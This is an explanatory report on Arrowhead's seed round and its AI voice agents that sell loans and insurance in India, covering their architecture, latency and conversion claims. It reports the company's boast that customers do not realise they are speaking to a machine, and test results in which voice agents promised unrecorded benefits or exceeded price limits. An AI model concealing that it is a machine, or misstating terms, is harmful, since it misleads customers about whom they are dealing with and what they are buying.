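# Arrowhead's $3 million seed round and AI sales calls in Indian financial services

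## The January 2026 funding round and the company behind it

Arrowhead is a company in Bengaluru, India, whose software calls people and sells them loans and insurance. On 7 January 2026 it announced that it had raised $3 million, about 270 million rupees, in a seed round led by Stellaris Venture Partners, an Indian venture capital firm. Five individuals also invested, according to Entrepreneur India's *Voice AI Startup Arrowhead Bags USD 3 Mn Funding* (2026): Kunal Shah, the founder of CRED, an app for paying credit card bills; Madhusudanan R, the founder of M2P, which sells payments software to banks; Keyur Rajiv Kashikar of Turtlemint, an insurance distributor; and Pramod Mohandas and Shadab Shamim of Kissht, an online lender.

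Arrowhead makes voice agents, which are software that holds spoken phone conversations. Many voice agents combine three programs. Speech recognition turns the customer's words into text, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) writes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Others use one model for all three jobs. Older automated phone lines offer a menu or follow a fixed script, whereas a voice agent can reply to unscripted questions. The company said in its announcement, carried in StartupTalky's *Arrowhead raises $3M led by Stellaris to build human-like Voice AI*, that its agents hold sales conversations of up to 20 minutes without customers realising they are talking to a machine. It also reported that its agents' conversion rate, the share of customers who buy, was 45% higher than that of human agents at one large client.

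Financial firms in India sell by phone partly because callers have been cheap to hire. Devyani Gupta, Arrowhead's chief executive, said in the announcement that Indian companies built large sales teams "because labour was considered inexpensive", and then faced training costs, staff turnover, uneven results and mis-selling (selling people products that do not suit them). She sells the alternative, so she has an interest in emphasising these problems. Phone calls also reach people whom other channels miss. The founder of an early Indian speech-software company recalled, in a conversation published by the venture capital firm Peak XV, pitching voice technology to banks and hospitals as a way to reach people who did not use their apps and had no branch or hospital nearby.

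Some of the products also need explaining. A health insurance policy can run to 20 pages of cover and exclusions, and a buyer may want to hear about them in Tamil or Bengali. But these calls are much alike, which makes them attractive to automate. Nasscom, the trade body of India's software industry, and Krisp, which sells voice software, listed financial services among the leading adopters of voice AI for this reason, according to IANS's *Voice AI adoption scales up in India* (2026). Across all sectors, they found 31% of organisations moving to limited production and 13% using voice AI at scale in several kinds of customer contact.

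### The terms of the round

A seed round is an early sale of shares in a young company, usually the first led by a venture capital fund. The lead investor normally negotiates the price, and smaller investors buy on the same terms. Angel investors are individuals who invest their own money.

Arrowhead did not publish a valuation with its announcement. Entrepreneur India, Outlook Business' *Voice AI Start-Up Arrowhead Raises $3M Led by Stellaris* and Pathak's *Voice AI startup Arrowhead raises $3 Mn in seed round* did not give one either. Without it, an outsider cannot work out how much Stellaris thought the company was worth or what share of it the founders gave up. If investors paid $3 million for new shares and the company was then worth $15 million, they would own a fifth of it; at $30 million, they would own a tenth. Arrowhead also did not say how much of the $3 million came from Stellaris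 and how much from the angels.

The company said it would spend the money on its core AI models, its engineering and sales teams, and raising its clients' conversion rates. The startup news site Inc42 gave more detail in *Arrowhead Raises $3 Mn To Scale Voice AI For BFSI Sales*, which survives in a blog's copy (BFSI is the Indian trade term for banking, financial services and insurance). It reported that most of the money would go on hiring and technology. Arrowhead was recruiting engineers, data scientists, staff to look after existing clients and staff to find new ones. It also planned to fine-tune its model in-house, which means training an existing model further on its own examples.

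Over the following 12 to 18 months, Arrowhead aimed to develop conversation models better suited to financial products and agents that respond to a caller's emotions. It also aimed to add text chat and messaging, and to run tens of thousands of calls at once, with agents replying less than 500 milliseconds after the customer stops speaking. Spread evenly over 18 months, $3 million is about $167,000 a month, in addition to whatever clients pay. That can support a modest team and some fine-tuning, but it is far too little to train a large language model from scratch.

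Up18 News carried a September 2026 press release, *Arrowhead AI Voice Agents Now Handle 40% of Inbound Customer Support Calls* (2026), in which Gupta said that Arrowhead had built its own small language model and cut the delay from about one second to about 500 milliseconds. She did not say whether the seed money had paid for the work.

Arrowhead's round was small for the voice AI industry. Fortune (2025) reported that Giga, a San Francisco company that makes voice agents for customer support, had raised $61 million two months earlier. That was a Series A, the larger round that typically follows a seed round, so Giga was at a later stage than Arrowhead. Inc42 also mentioned that smallest.ai, another voice company, raised $8 million in late 2025.

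### How Stellaris invests

Stellaris closed its third fund at $300 million in November 2024. It planned to back 25 to 30 companies from it over three years, with no cheque above $10 million, according to Inc42's *Stellaris’ Alok Goyal On How SaaS Bets Are Evolving*. Most of the fund is for first investments, with some reserved for later rounds in the same companies. Even if all of Arrowhead's $3 million came from this fund, it would be only 1% of the total.

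The size of that commitment affects how strongly it supports Arrowhead's claims. A venture fund expects many of its companies to fail and a few to cover the losses, so it can sensibly back a company whose claims are only plausible if the gain would be large were they true. Stellaris presumably looked at Arrowhead's accounts and spoke to its clients before investing, but it has published no findings of its own about how well the agents sell.

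Stellaris made its name backing companies that sell business software by subscription, such as Whatfix and Slintel. Inc42 described how the firm's interests had shifted from general software for all kinds of companies to software for a single industry. The firm was also looking for companies that use AI to turn services into products, so that clients buy software instead of paying for people's time, and for consumer AI, particularly in finance, education and health care. All of these are applications that companies can build on AI models others have trained.

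Arrowhead fits two of those interests, since it sells mainly to one industry and its product does the work of a call centre. Arab Founders' *India-Based Startup Arrowhead Raises $3M Seed Round to Scale AI Sales Agents* reported that Gupta credits the narrow focus for the company's results. Vardhan Dharnidharka, the Stellaris principal who led the deal, cited demand as his reason. He said bank heads were ordering their whole organisations to adopt AI, and he estimated the Indian market for voice AI in finance at $3 billion.

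### From meeting notes to sales calls

Gupta studied statistics at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and then worked for the Boston Consulting Group from August 2017 to October 2020, according to Stackforce's *Devyani Gupta*, a copy of her professional profile. From July to September 2022 she was a founder in residence at Antler, an investor that takes in would-be founders before they have a company. Her profile dates her work at Arrowhead from October 2022. The company did not begin with phone calls.

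At the end of that year Gupta launched a small calendar product, described in *Time Wrapped 2022 by Arrowhead*, that showed people where their time had gone over the past twelve months, whom they had met most and what their "meeting personality" was. She used the launch to recruit testers for a larger Arrowhead app. An old entry on the recruitment site Wellfound, *Arrowhead careers*, describes what appears to be that app as a "Chat GPT for meetings" that would take notes, search a user's past discussions and bring back forgotten ones.

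Vengadanathan Srinivasan, the other founder, is a software engineer who has worked for more than ten years at companies including Amazon's cloud business, Uber, Airbnb and the staff-management software company Rippling. He calls himself co-founder and chief technology officer on the company's blog, *Arrowhead AI*. He may have joined after the company started. Gupta introduced herself in her launch post as the "founder of Arrowhead" and mentioned no partner, and the Wellfound entry includes an advertisement for a chief technology officer or senior technical lead, at 2.4 to 3.6 million rupees a year and up to 1% of the shares.

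Arrowhead switched to sales calls some time after the beginning of 2023. The change had evidently taken hold by August 2025, because Arrowhead reported that its annual recurring revenue (its current subscription income expressed as a yearly figure) grew fivefold between that month and October. The company also told Inc42 that revenue had risen fourfold over "the last few months". It gave no amounts for either increase. The only amount on record is the $100,000 in annual recurring revenue mentioned in the old Wellfound advertisement, and it is unclear whether that income came from meetings or from calls. If revenue grew fivefold from that base, Arrowhead would still be a very small company.

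Sources disagree about when the company started. Arab Founders gives 2023, while Inc42 gives 2022. *BFSI focused Voice AI startup Arrowhead raises $3-M*, an entry from Venture Intelligence, a firm that compiles data on Indian investment deals, also gives 2022. The earlier year is much better supported, because Gupta's profile and her launch post both show Arrowhead operating before the end of 2022.

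The sources disagree more widely about how much the company had raised before Stellaris invested. The blog's copy of the Inc42 article gives an earlier round of "around $20K", Wellfound gives $300,000 and Venture Intelligence gives about $320,000. The last figure is the most credible. Venture Intelligence cites Inc42 among its sources, so the blog's $20,000 is probably $320,000 with a digit missing, and Wellfound's number looks like the same sum rounded down. A directory entry, Azarian Growth Agency's *Arrowhead*, dates the earlier round to 9 February 2024, but it also gives the founding date as 1 January 2022, nine months before the start date on Gupta's profile, so its dates are not very reliable. If the $320,000 figure is right, the seed round brought in more than nine times as much as the company had raised before.

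### What Arrowhead sells, and to whom

Inc42 divided the company's business into three lines. For lenders, the agents sell loans and chase repayments. For insurers, they sell health, life and motor policies and persuade existing customers to renew. For investment firms, they sell mutual funds and fixed deposits. In nearly all of this work, the agents call the customers. The September 2026 press release announced that Arrowhead's agents now also answer calls at Kissht, from borrowers who want to know why the lender rejected their application or who want to cancel a payment mandate.

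A new client supplies a call script and recordings of past calls, and Arrowhead promises a working agent in less than two weeks, according to *Arrowhead*, a summary of the company's website in the Voice AI Space directory. The client can choose data centres in India or Singapore, or run the system on its own premises. Sources differ on how many languages the agents speak. Inc42, the only source with a complete list, named seven (Hindi, English, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada and Bengali) and reported that the agents can switch between them mid-call. Voice AI Space gives the number as more than ten, including Malay, and Azarian as more than fifty.

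In January 2026 Arrowhead claimed more than 50 customers and named ten of them: Paytm, Kissht, Turtlemint, InsuranceDekho, Aditya Birla Capital, Bank of Baroda's credit card business, Mudra Fincorp, Equentis, upGrad and Tata 1mg. Inc42 described all 50 as financial clients, which cannot be quite right if the named ones count towards the total, because Tata 1mg is an online pharmacy and upGrad sells online courses. Arab Founders lists those two separately, as a first step outside finance. The number of customers is also a poor measure of scale, since a client that uses the agents for one type of call counts the same as one that uses them for its whole sales operation.

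Arrowhead has legal entities in India and the United States but works mostly from India. Its known deployments abroad are in Malaysia, where Inc42 reported that it serves a large bank and a debt-collection firm, both unnamed. Gupta already knew the country, having gone to school in Kuala Lumpur and interned there as a student at Kenanga, a Malaysian financial group. The company planned to expand further in Southeast Asia and into the Middle East during 2026.

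### Investors who are also customers

Arrowhead's announcement describes all five angel investors as customers, and Outlook Business called them "customer-investors". The description is a little loose, because the five invested as individuals, while companies buy the automated sales calls. Kashikar, Mohandas and Shamim are connected to Kissht and Turtlemint, which are on the published client list. CRED and M2P are not on the list, but it is only a selection, so both may well be clients. Arrowhead did not describe what either bought.

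The overlap counts in the company's favour. An executive at a client can compare the agents' sales with the human team's, using records that an ordinary investor would struggle to obtain. When several such people invest their own money, that is stronger evidence than a testimonial, which involves no financial risk. How much stronger depends on the amounts, since an angel can invest a token sum to stay close to a promising supplier. Arrowhead has not published the amounts.

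The same overlap makes these people's later accounts of the product less reliable. An executive who owns shares in a supplier gains when that supplier looks successful, and may also have a say in whether his employer renews the contract. Even an honest executive may prefer to mention good months over bad ones. The press release about Kissht quotes "Shadab, Product and Build Owner at Kissht" on how much faster the agents finish a call than the human staff. This is apparently Shadab Shamim, the angel investor, but the release does not mention his investment in Arrowhead, so a reader can easily miss the connection.

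The release quotes Suraj Shetty, Kissht's head of customer experience, who is not a named investor, although two of his colleagues are. The only customer quoted in the January announcement is Shrey Agarwal, a vice president at Paytm. Neither he nor anyone else from Paytm is on the list of angel investors, so his account of the agents is more independent than Shetty's, though Arrowhead still chose which customer to quote.

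## How a voice agent conducts a 20-minute sales call

Arrowhead has described only parts of its system. In its January announcement, carried by StartupTalky, the company credited calls of up to 20 minutes to a "completely home-grown orchestration layer". This software coordinates the models, the phone line, the client's data and the rules during a call. In September the company added that it had built its own small language model. It did not identify the speech recogniser or the synthetic voice in either statement. A separate language model suggests a chain of recogniser, language model and voice, which *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes as the design of most practical systems. Beyond that, the best guide to an Arrowhead call is how other companies and researchers build such agents.

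### From the first ring to the first reply

Suppose an insurer wants to sell a health policy to a woman in Nagpur whose father has diabetes. The orchestration layer takes her number from the insurer's list, uses the dialling software to call it, and starts the agent when she picks up. By then it has usually loaded her name, age, existing policies and the sales script into the language model's instructions. Arrowhead has disclosed this step for one client, Kissht, where the agents answer incoming calls. The software there fetches the customer's details and application status before the call connects, Up18 News reported.

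When she speaks, her voice arrives in pieces of about 20 milliseconds, and the recogniser turns them into text immediately, revising earlier words as it goes. The system then has to detect when she has finished, most simply by waiting for a silence. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain, built at the software company Salesforce, that waited for 700 milliseconds of silence. A shorter wait makes the agent faster but also more likely to cut in while she is thinking. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has noted that background noise can also trigger a reply too early.

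Other detectors use a small model to predict whether the speaker sounds finished. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested two of these in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026). They played recordings of a Mexican haulier haggling over a freight price to three agents. Two chained together the same speech recogniser, language model and voice, but used different orchestration software, Pipecat and LiveKit. The third, OpenAI's GPT-Live, takes in speech and produces speech directly. LiveKit's detector usually took 578 milliseconds, but in 31% of replies it wrongly predicted that the haulier had more to say and waited 2.5 seconds.

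The language model now receives the transcript, the conversation so far and its instructions. The customer has asked whether the policy covers her father's diabetes. The model should output a tool call, which is a request to search the policy document, because it could invent a waiting period if it answered from its training alone. The orchestration layer runs the search and returns the relevant clause, and the model writes a reply from it. The search took about a second in the freight tests. One way to shorten the wait is to start the search while the customer is still talking. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) reports that this cut the median wait from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds for an assistant running on a mobile device.

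A voice agent can use fixed rules instead of a language model for some decisions. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a Hindi phone agent that enrols mothers in a health programme. One language model extracts the caller's answers, ordinary code checks them and picks the next question, and a second language model phrases it. An insurer could collect a customer's age, medical history and chosen cover in the same way, and leave the language model to deal with her doubts and objections. Arrowhead has disclosed one such rule, which bars the repayment agent it is developing for Kissht from calculating, estimating or rounding any financial figure.

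The orchestration layer collects words from the language model until they form a sentence, then sends that sentence to the synthetic voice while the model writes the next one. The customer therefore starts hearing the reply before the model has finished writing it.

### Interruptions and transfers

If the customer starts talking over the agent, the orchestration layer has to stop the audio, discard the rest of the agent's reply and send her words to the recogniser. But often she only says "haan" or "ok" to show that she is listening. Popoca Moran and colleagues played such words while voice agents were speaking. With default settings, the Pipecat chain stopped speaking 26 times out of 28 and the LiveKit chain 21 times out of 22.

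Some of these mistakes led an agent to close a deal. In one call the haulier wanted 18,000 pesos and said "ok" while the agent was still raising its offer to sixteen thousand and something. The agent recorded an agreement at 16,500 and hung up. In 15 calls with each agent, this kind of error occurred three times with Pipecat, twice with LiveKit and never with GPT-Live. The numbers are small, and both frameworks have settings that might prevent it. But an insurance agent with the same fault could record consent that the customer never gave. The researchers' remedy is to have the code check that the other party heard the whole price and accepted it with more than an "ok" spoken over the agent.

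The orchestration layer also controls the transfer to a person. Voice AI Space lists Arrowhead's features as including interruption handling and transfers for questions the agent cannot answer. At Kissht, if a customer mentions the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, the software transfers the call immediately, without the agent trying to reply. A rule like that is easy to write and test, but it is harder to write one for a customer who misunderstands what she is buying but doesn't say so.

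### Where the milliseconds go

The Salesforce and LiveKit chains show how long each step takes. All figures are in milliseconds, and most are medians.

| Step | Salesforce chain | LiveKit chain |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that the customer has finished | 700 | 578 |
| Speech recognition | 337 to 402 | 237, during the wait above |
| First words from the language model | 296 | 680 |
| Completing the first sentence | 143 | – |
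| First audio from the synthetic voice | 316 | – |
| Carrying audio over the network | – | 637 |
| Total delay reported | 755 | 2,110 |
| Extra time for a lookup | – | 1,121 |

Salesforce's total of 755 milliseconds is lower partly because it includes only the language model, the first sentence and the voice, and excludes the silence and recognition. If recognition finishes during the silence, a customer would wait about 1,455 milliseconds, plus whatever the phone network adds. *X-Talk* (2025), which describes another chain, also leaves a 500-millisecond silence out of its delay figures. OpenAI published a delay of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, while Popoca Moran and colleagues measured 2.4 seconds at the listener's end. Most of the difference was time the audio spent travelling through the network and OpenAI's service.

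Arrowhead reportedly cut its latency from about one second to about 500 milliseconds, but it did not say when the measurement starts and ends. The shortest silence setting in the freight tests was 200 milliseconds, and the commercial voice that Salesforce used typically needs about 220 to produce its first sound. Together they would leave 80 of the 500 milliseconds for the language model and the phone network. Arrowhead may have much faster components, or may predict the end of a turn instead of waiting for it. More probably, its 500 milliseconds begin once the system has detected that the customer has finished speaking, so the customer waits somewhat longer than that. The improvement would still be real if Arrowhead measured both figures in the same way.

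Even a true half-second delay would be slower than most human replies. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the most common gap between speakers, across ten languages, is under 200 milliseconds.

Delay also grows with the number of simultaneous calls. NVIDIA's *Which speech models are good enough to run a voice assistant* gives the company's own figures for a chain running on three of its H100 processors, with a delay of under a second for up to 32 conversations and one second for 64. At that rate, 10,000 simultaneous calls would need roughly 470 processors, and Arrowhead plans for tens of thousands of calls. Arrowhead therefore has a strong financial reason to use a smaller model, in addition to keeping delays short in conversation.

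### What a small language model gains and loses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor reads the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and calculates with them. A model with fewer parameters requires less reading and calculation, so it starts replying sooner and the same machine can serve more calls. A company can also run a small model on its own servers, which avoids sending requests to an outside provider and waiting in its queue. Qiu and colleagues got the first token in 337 milliseconds from a 7-billion-parameter model on their own server, compared with 457 milliseconds from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini over the internet.

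That 120-millisecond saving is well short of the half-second Arrowhead reported. Arrowhead's previous language model may have been slower than GPT-4.1-mini, or the company may have improved other parts of the chain at the same time.

Smaller models generally know less and reason less well. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested speech-to-speech models on phone tasks in banking, insurance, travel, health care and logistics, and on guiding a pedestrian through a city. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43% of the tasks, and its mini version completed 19%. The mini version also misheard spoken credentials, such as account details, about twice as often.

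A company can limit the loss by training the model on one job and surrounding it with rules. In the tests by Dalmia and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash extracted the right answers in 96.0% of turns, against 99.8% for OpenAI's larger GPT-5.5. With accurate transcripts, though, both filled in nearly every field of the form correctly, because the rules caught many of the smaller model's mistakes. Arrowhead can train on recordings of its clients' sales calls, so it may get a similar benefit. But a form has a known list of questions, whereas a customer considering health insurance may ask how a policy compares with the one her employer provides, and a company can't write rules for every version of that question.

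### One model instead of a chain

A speech-to-speech model can use the customer's tone, which a chain of components loses when it converts her speech to text, as *ChipChat* (2025) points out. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) adds that a single model avoids the delays and clumsy handovers between components. The two designs overlap, however, because GPT-Live passes difficult reasoning and lookups to a separate text model.

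GPT-Live's median wait in the freight tests was 2,445 milliseconds, compared with 2,616 for Pipecat and 3,090 for LiveKit, but its lead over Pipecat was within the margin of error. Pipecat was faster when no lookup was needed. GPT-Live made its first sound about half a second before Pipecat, but that sound was often a filler such as "let me check", which may make it feel quicker than it is.

Faster replies also bring more interruptions. *IndicFDB* (Roy, Banga and colleagues, 2026) tested speech-to-speech models on conversations in ten languages spoken in India. In Hindi, GPT-Live replied after 0.18 seconds on average, but it stayed silent through the speaker's pauses in only 62% of samples. In Bengali, it did so in 24%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live waited through every pause in all ten languages and took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds to reply. No model that replied within a second on average waited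 through much more than 90% of pauses. (GPT-Live's times are far shorter here than in the freight tests, probably because the simple exchanges needed no lookups and the timing excluded most of the audio's transmission.) Arrowhead has not said how often its agents interrupt, and with a delay of about 500 milliseconds, that would be as useful to know as the delay itself.

OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live, so a 20-minute call costs $1, or about 90 rupees, before the separate charge for the text model. OpenAI's speech recogniser costs $0.017 a minute, or 34 cents a call, according to *GPT-Live-Transcribe*. A system that chains that recogniser to a language model and a synthetic voice would be cheaper if those two together cost less than 66 cents a call. A company that runs its own models pays for servers instead of minutes, so its cost per call depends on how busy it keeps them.

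For an insurer, control of the wording probably matters more than either. In a chain, the reply exists as text before anyone hears it, so software can check a premium against the database and block a wrong one. A model that talks while a lookup is still running offers less protection. In the freight tests, the agents were allowed to offer extra benefits only after a tool had recorded them. GPT-Live mentioned unrecorded benefits in 61 of 77 calls, against 16 for Pipecat and 20 for LiveKit. In insurance, the equivalent would be promising cover that the policy does not contain. GPT-Live also once offered 24,000 pesos when the limit was 21,000.

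Chains are also easier to audit because they can keep the transcript that the language model received, the text it wrote and the result of every lookup. An investigator can then tell whether a wrong answer began with the recogniser or the language model. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) could assess chains from this text, but had to transcribe the speech-to-speech models' audio afterwards. GPT-Live supplies transcripts, but its internal steps remain hidden. A chain's log can also mislead, so an auditor would need the recording as well. In the 16,500-peso call, the log contained the agent's entire message, including a request for confirmation, but the haulier had heard only the opening words.

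The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the freight tests, GPT-Live misheard 3% of money amounts and the two chains misheard about 13%, although both chains used the same recogniser and another might have done better. Chains did better in older Hindi tests. In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a chain of a recogniser and an 8-billion-parameter language model filled in the details of a single tool call correctly 76% of the time, while the best of three speech models of similar size did so 63% of the time.

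### How errors add up over 100 turns

A 20-minute call with a new turn every 12 seconds has 100 turns. If each turn has an independent 99% chance of going right, the chance that all of them go right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per turn, that chance rises to about 90%. An improvement too small to notice in a short demonstration can therefore determine whether most long calls contain a mistake.

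An agent that can repair its errors is more likely to finish a call without a lasting one. If the error rate per turn is *e* and the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of finishing a call of *n* turns without a lasting error is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. In a 100-turn call with an error rate of 1%, repairing half the errors raises that chance from 37% to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as making a tenth as many errors. But repairs take extra turns, and a customer who has to repeat herself may hang up.

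An agent can repair only the errors it detects. Code can reject a nine-digit phone number or a birth date in the future, but it will accept a wrong figure that looks reasonable. In one freight scenario, the haulier said "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". The recogniser usually dropped the "five hundred", and of the 12 replies that revealed which figure they were based on, 11 were based on 18,000. The obvious safeguard is to repeat every amount and ask the customer to confirm it.

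Real errors are not independent either. A mistake early in a call can cause others, as when an agent in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) mishears a name and then cannot verify the caller's identity. Errors also cluster in calls with bad lines or difficult requests, so more calls are free of errors than the simple calculation predicts, and the rest have more errors each. The results of Bhosale and colleagues show this clustering across whole tasks. GPT-Realtime-2.1 succeeded in 43% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded on all three attempts at 8% of tasks. It did so on 21%, because some tasks were consistently easier than others.

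Many errors, such as a missed pleasantry, do not affect the sale, but one wrong statement about a policy exclusion can invalidate an otherwise perfect call. A client would therefore learn more from the rate of serious, uncorrected errors than from the share of flawless calls.

### Indian speech on a phone line

Many of these errors begin in the recogniser. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recognisers on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations in 15 Indian languages. The study measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken, and accepted alternative spellings. The table gives the results for six of the seven languages that Inc42 listed for Arrowhead. The test did not include the seventh, English.

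| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Indic Conformer | Deepgram Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| Bengali | 6.1% | 8.5% | 10.7% | 28.9% |
| Tamil | 14.2% | 15.7% | 19.9% | 67.8% |
| Kannada | 16.3% | 19.9% | 21.4% | 53.7% |
| Telugu | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.7% | 43.1% |
| Malayalam | 18.9% | 21.7% | 26.0% | – |

Sarvam Audio, from an Indian company, had the lowest error rate in 13 of the 15 languages. The gap between Hindi and the four southern languages is partly due to how errors are counted, since southern words tend to be longer and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error. Even so, an agent that works well in Hindi may work much less well in Malayalam. Deepgram Nova-3, the recogniser in both the Salesforce and the freight chains, got about two in three Tamil words wrong, so a design that works in English or Spanish may need a different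 recogniser in India.

Accents widen the range further. Average error rates ran from about 4% in one district to 44% in another. They reached 55% to 65% for people living in Tamil Nadu who spoke Chhattisgarhi, a central Indian language.

Phone conditions also make speech harder to recognise. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 13% on the clearest quarter of the recordings to 23% on the poorest. Short utterances were harder too, because they give the recogniser less context. Amazon's error rate was 10% for utterances longer than five seconds and 19% for those under two. Sales calls are full of short answers, and some are among the most important words the customer says, such as a yes or no to a question about existing illness.

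Many customers also switch languages mid-sentence. In a Hindi conversation about insurance, "premium", "claim" and "waiting period" may all be in English, so the switched words are often the important ones. *CoSE-E* (2026), a test of speech in business settings, found that switching significantly raised the error rate in 39 of 62 comparisons. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) found that, in Hindi speech, Google's Chirp 3 substituted a wrong word for 10.2% of Hindi words and 12.8% of English ones, while Shrutam-HindiASR-1.0 did so for 12.8% and 28.3%. The best systems therefore handle English words almost as well as Hindi ones, at least in Hindi speech. Arrowhead claims that its agents can switch languages during a call, but it has published no error rates.

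The damage done by a poor transcript depends partly on the language model. Dalmia and colleagues measured the share of form fields their agent got right with perfect transcripts and with transcripts of real Hindi recordings. The largest drop was 41 percentage points, with the language model GLM-5.1 and the recogniser Scribe v2. With the same recogniser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 7 points. A company that changes its language model to save time therefore needs to test the whole chain again, using real recordings of its own customers.

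## The results Arrowhead reports from its customers

In its January announcement, carried by StartupTalky, Arrowhead reported results from three clients. Its AI agents sell health insurance in full-length calls for "one of India's largest financial institutions", which it did not name. Arrowhead said that the agents have completely replaced manual calling there and that their conversion rate is 45% higher than that of human agents. A second unnamed company had too few staff to call every customer whose insurance was due for renewal. The agents reached all of them, and the renewal rate rose by 20%. The third client is the payments company Paytm, whose vice president Shrey Agarwal credited the agents with up to 45% higher conversion and with reaching up to 15 times as many customers as before.

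Larger figures also circulate. The announcement's subheading reads "up to 50% higher conversions than human agents", but none of the three clients has a reported gain that high. Outlook Business gave the figure as a range of 45% to 50%, which is a stronger claim because "up to 50%" could include clients who gained 10% or nothing. The directory Voice AI Space repeats a claim of up to 80% or more. Neither Arrowhead nor the directory has linked the 50% or 80% figure to a client or explained how it was measured.

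An "up to" figure is the best result, and the best of many results is partly luck. If ten clients each gave 1,000 customers to the agents and 1,000 to human callers, and both groups were equally good, selling to 2% of customers on average, the best of the ten results would typically show the agents about 60% ahead. The health-insurance figure is more informative because Arrowhead reported it without "up to", as the result of one deployment, though Arrowhead chose which deployment to describe.

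### What a 45% gain could consist of

Arrowhead has not published the human agents' conversion rate. If the agents sell to 2% of the customers they call, a 45% gain raises the rate to 2.9%, or nine more sales per thousand customers. If they sell to 10%, the same gain adds 45 sales per thousand.

The meaning of a conversion rate also depends on whether it covers everyone called or only those who answer. Suppose human agents call 1,000 people, 400 answer and 20 buy. The software calls the same people more often and at better times, so 580 answer and 29 buy. The conversion rate is 45% higher among everyone called, but it is 5% in both cases among those who answered. The software got more people to answer but was no better at selling to them.

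Small trials can easily produce a gain of this size by chance. If the agents made 29 sales and the comparison group made 20, with 1,000 customers in each group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) would run from 17% fewer sales for the agents to about two and a half times as many.

The number of customers needed for a reliable test follows from a standard formula. If *p*₁ is the human conversion rate and *p*₂ is the agents' rate, each group needs about

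*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The table applies the formula to a 45% gain at several base rates.

| Human conversion rate | Agents' rate after a 45% gain | Customers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.725% | 18,900 |
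| 1% | 1.45% | 9,400 |
| 2% | 2.9% | 4,600 |
| 5% | 7.25% | 1,800 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 830 |

A large financial institution that has moved all its health-insurance calls to software has probably called far more than 4,600 people, so chance is less of a worry here than in a short trial. A bigger worry is that the AI agents and the human callers may have had different kinds of customers.

The usual way to prevent this is to have a computer randomly divide one list of customers between the AI agents and the human callers. Arrowhead has not mentioned doing this. Without it, differences in lead quality can produce the whole gain. Suppose 4% of people who have just asked for a quote will buy, and 1% of those who asked a month ago, whoever calls them. If recent enquirers make up 60% of the AI agents' customers and only 30% of the human callers', the AI agents will sell to 2.8% and the human callers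 to 1.9%, a gain of 47% with no difference in selling skill. The client would still benefit from that gain if the software had created it by calling new enquirers sooner, but not if a manager had simply given the software the better list.

A client that has replaced all its human callers also has none left to compare the AI agents with. The 45% must come either from a trial before the change or from a comparison with earlier months, and demand for insurance can shift between months for other reasons. For example, India abolished its 18% goods and services tax on individual health policies on 22 September 2025, which made them cheaper. Arrowhead did not give dates for its comparison, so readers cannot tell whether the tax cut affected it.

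None of this makes a 45% gain implausible. Arrowhead aims to copy the behaviour of a client's best salespeople, and call centres with high staff turnover always have some beginners. If half of a team sells to 1% of customers and the other half to 3%, the team averages 2%. An AI agent that sells to 2.9% beats that average by 45% but is still slightly worse than the better half. The agents could therefore achieve the gain by matching a competent employee on every call, without being unusually persuasive.

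The announcement also doesn't report what happened after the sale. Cancellations would have to be very high to erase the gain. If people sell 20 policies and one buyer cancels, 19 remain, and ten of the AI agents' 29 buyers would have to cancel to leave the same number. Mis-selling is harder to rule out, because a customer may not discover that her policy excludes an illness until she makes a claim, perhaps years later. To check, a client would have to track complaints and rejected claims over that time, both for customers who bought from people and for those who bought from the AI agents. By January 2026, Arrowhead's agents had not been selling long enough to have much of this data.

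### Calling more people and selling better

Agarwal's statement about Paytm combines two advantages, persuasion (the share of customers who buy when the agent calls) and reach (the number of customers the agent calls). Reach matters far more at the scale he describes.

If human callers phone 1,000 customers and sell to 2% of them, they make 20 sales. If AI agents phone 15,000 and sell to 2.9%, they make 435. The agents would still make 300 sales at the human rate of 2%, and 150 at half that rate, which is more than seven times the human total. In this example, they would match the human callers' 20 sales if one customer in 750 bought.

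Both of Agarwal's figures are maximums, and they may come from different campaigns, so the 435 is an upper bound even if the 2% base rate is right. He also compared the volume of calls with what Paytm managed "previously" without saying how many people worked on those calls, and a fifteenfold increase is easier to achieve over a small team than a large one.

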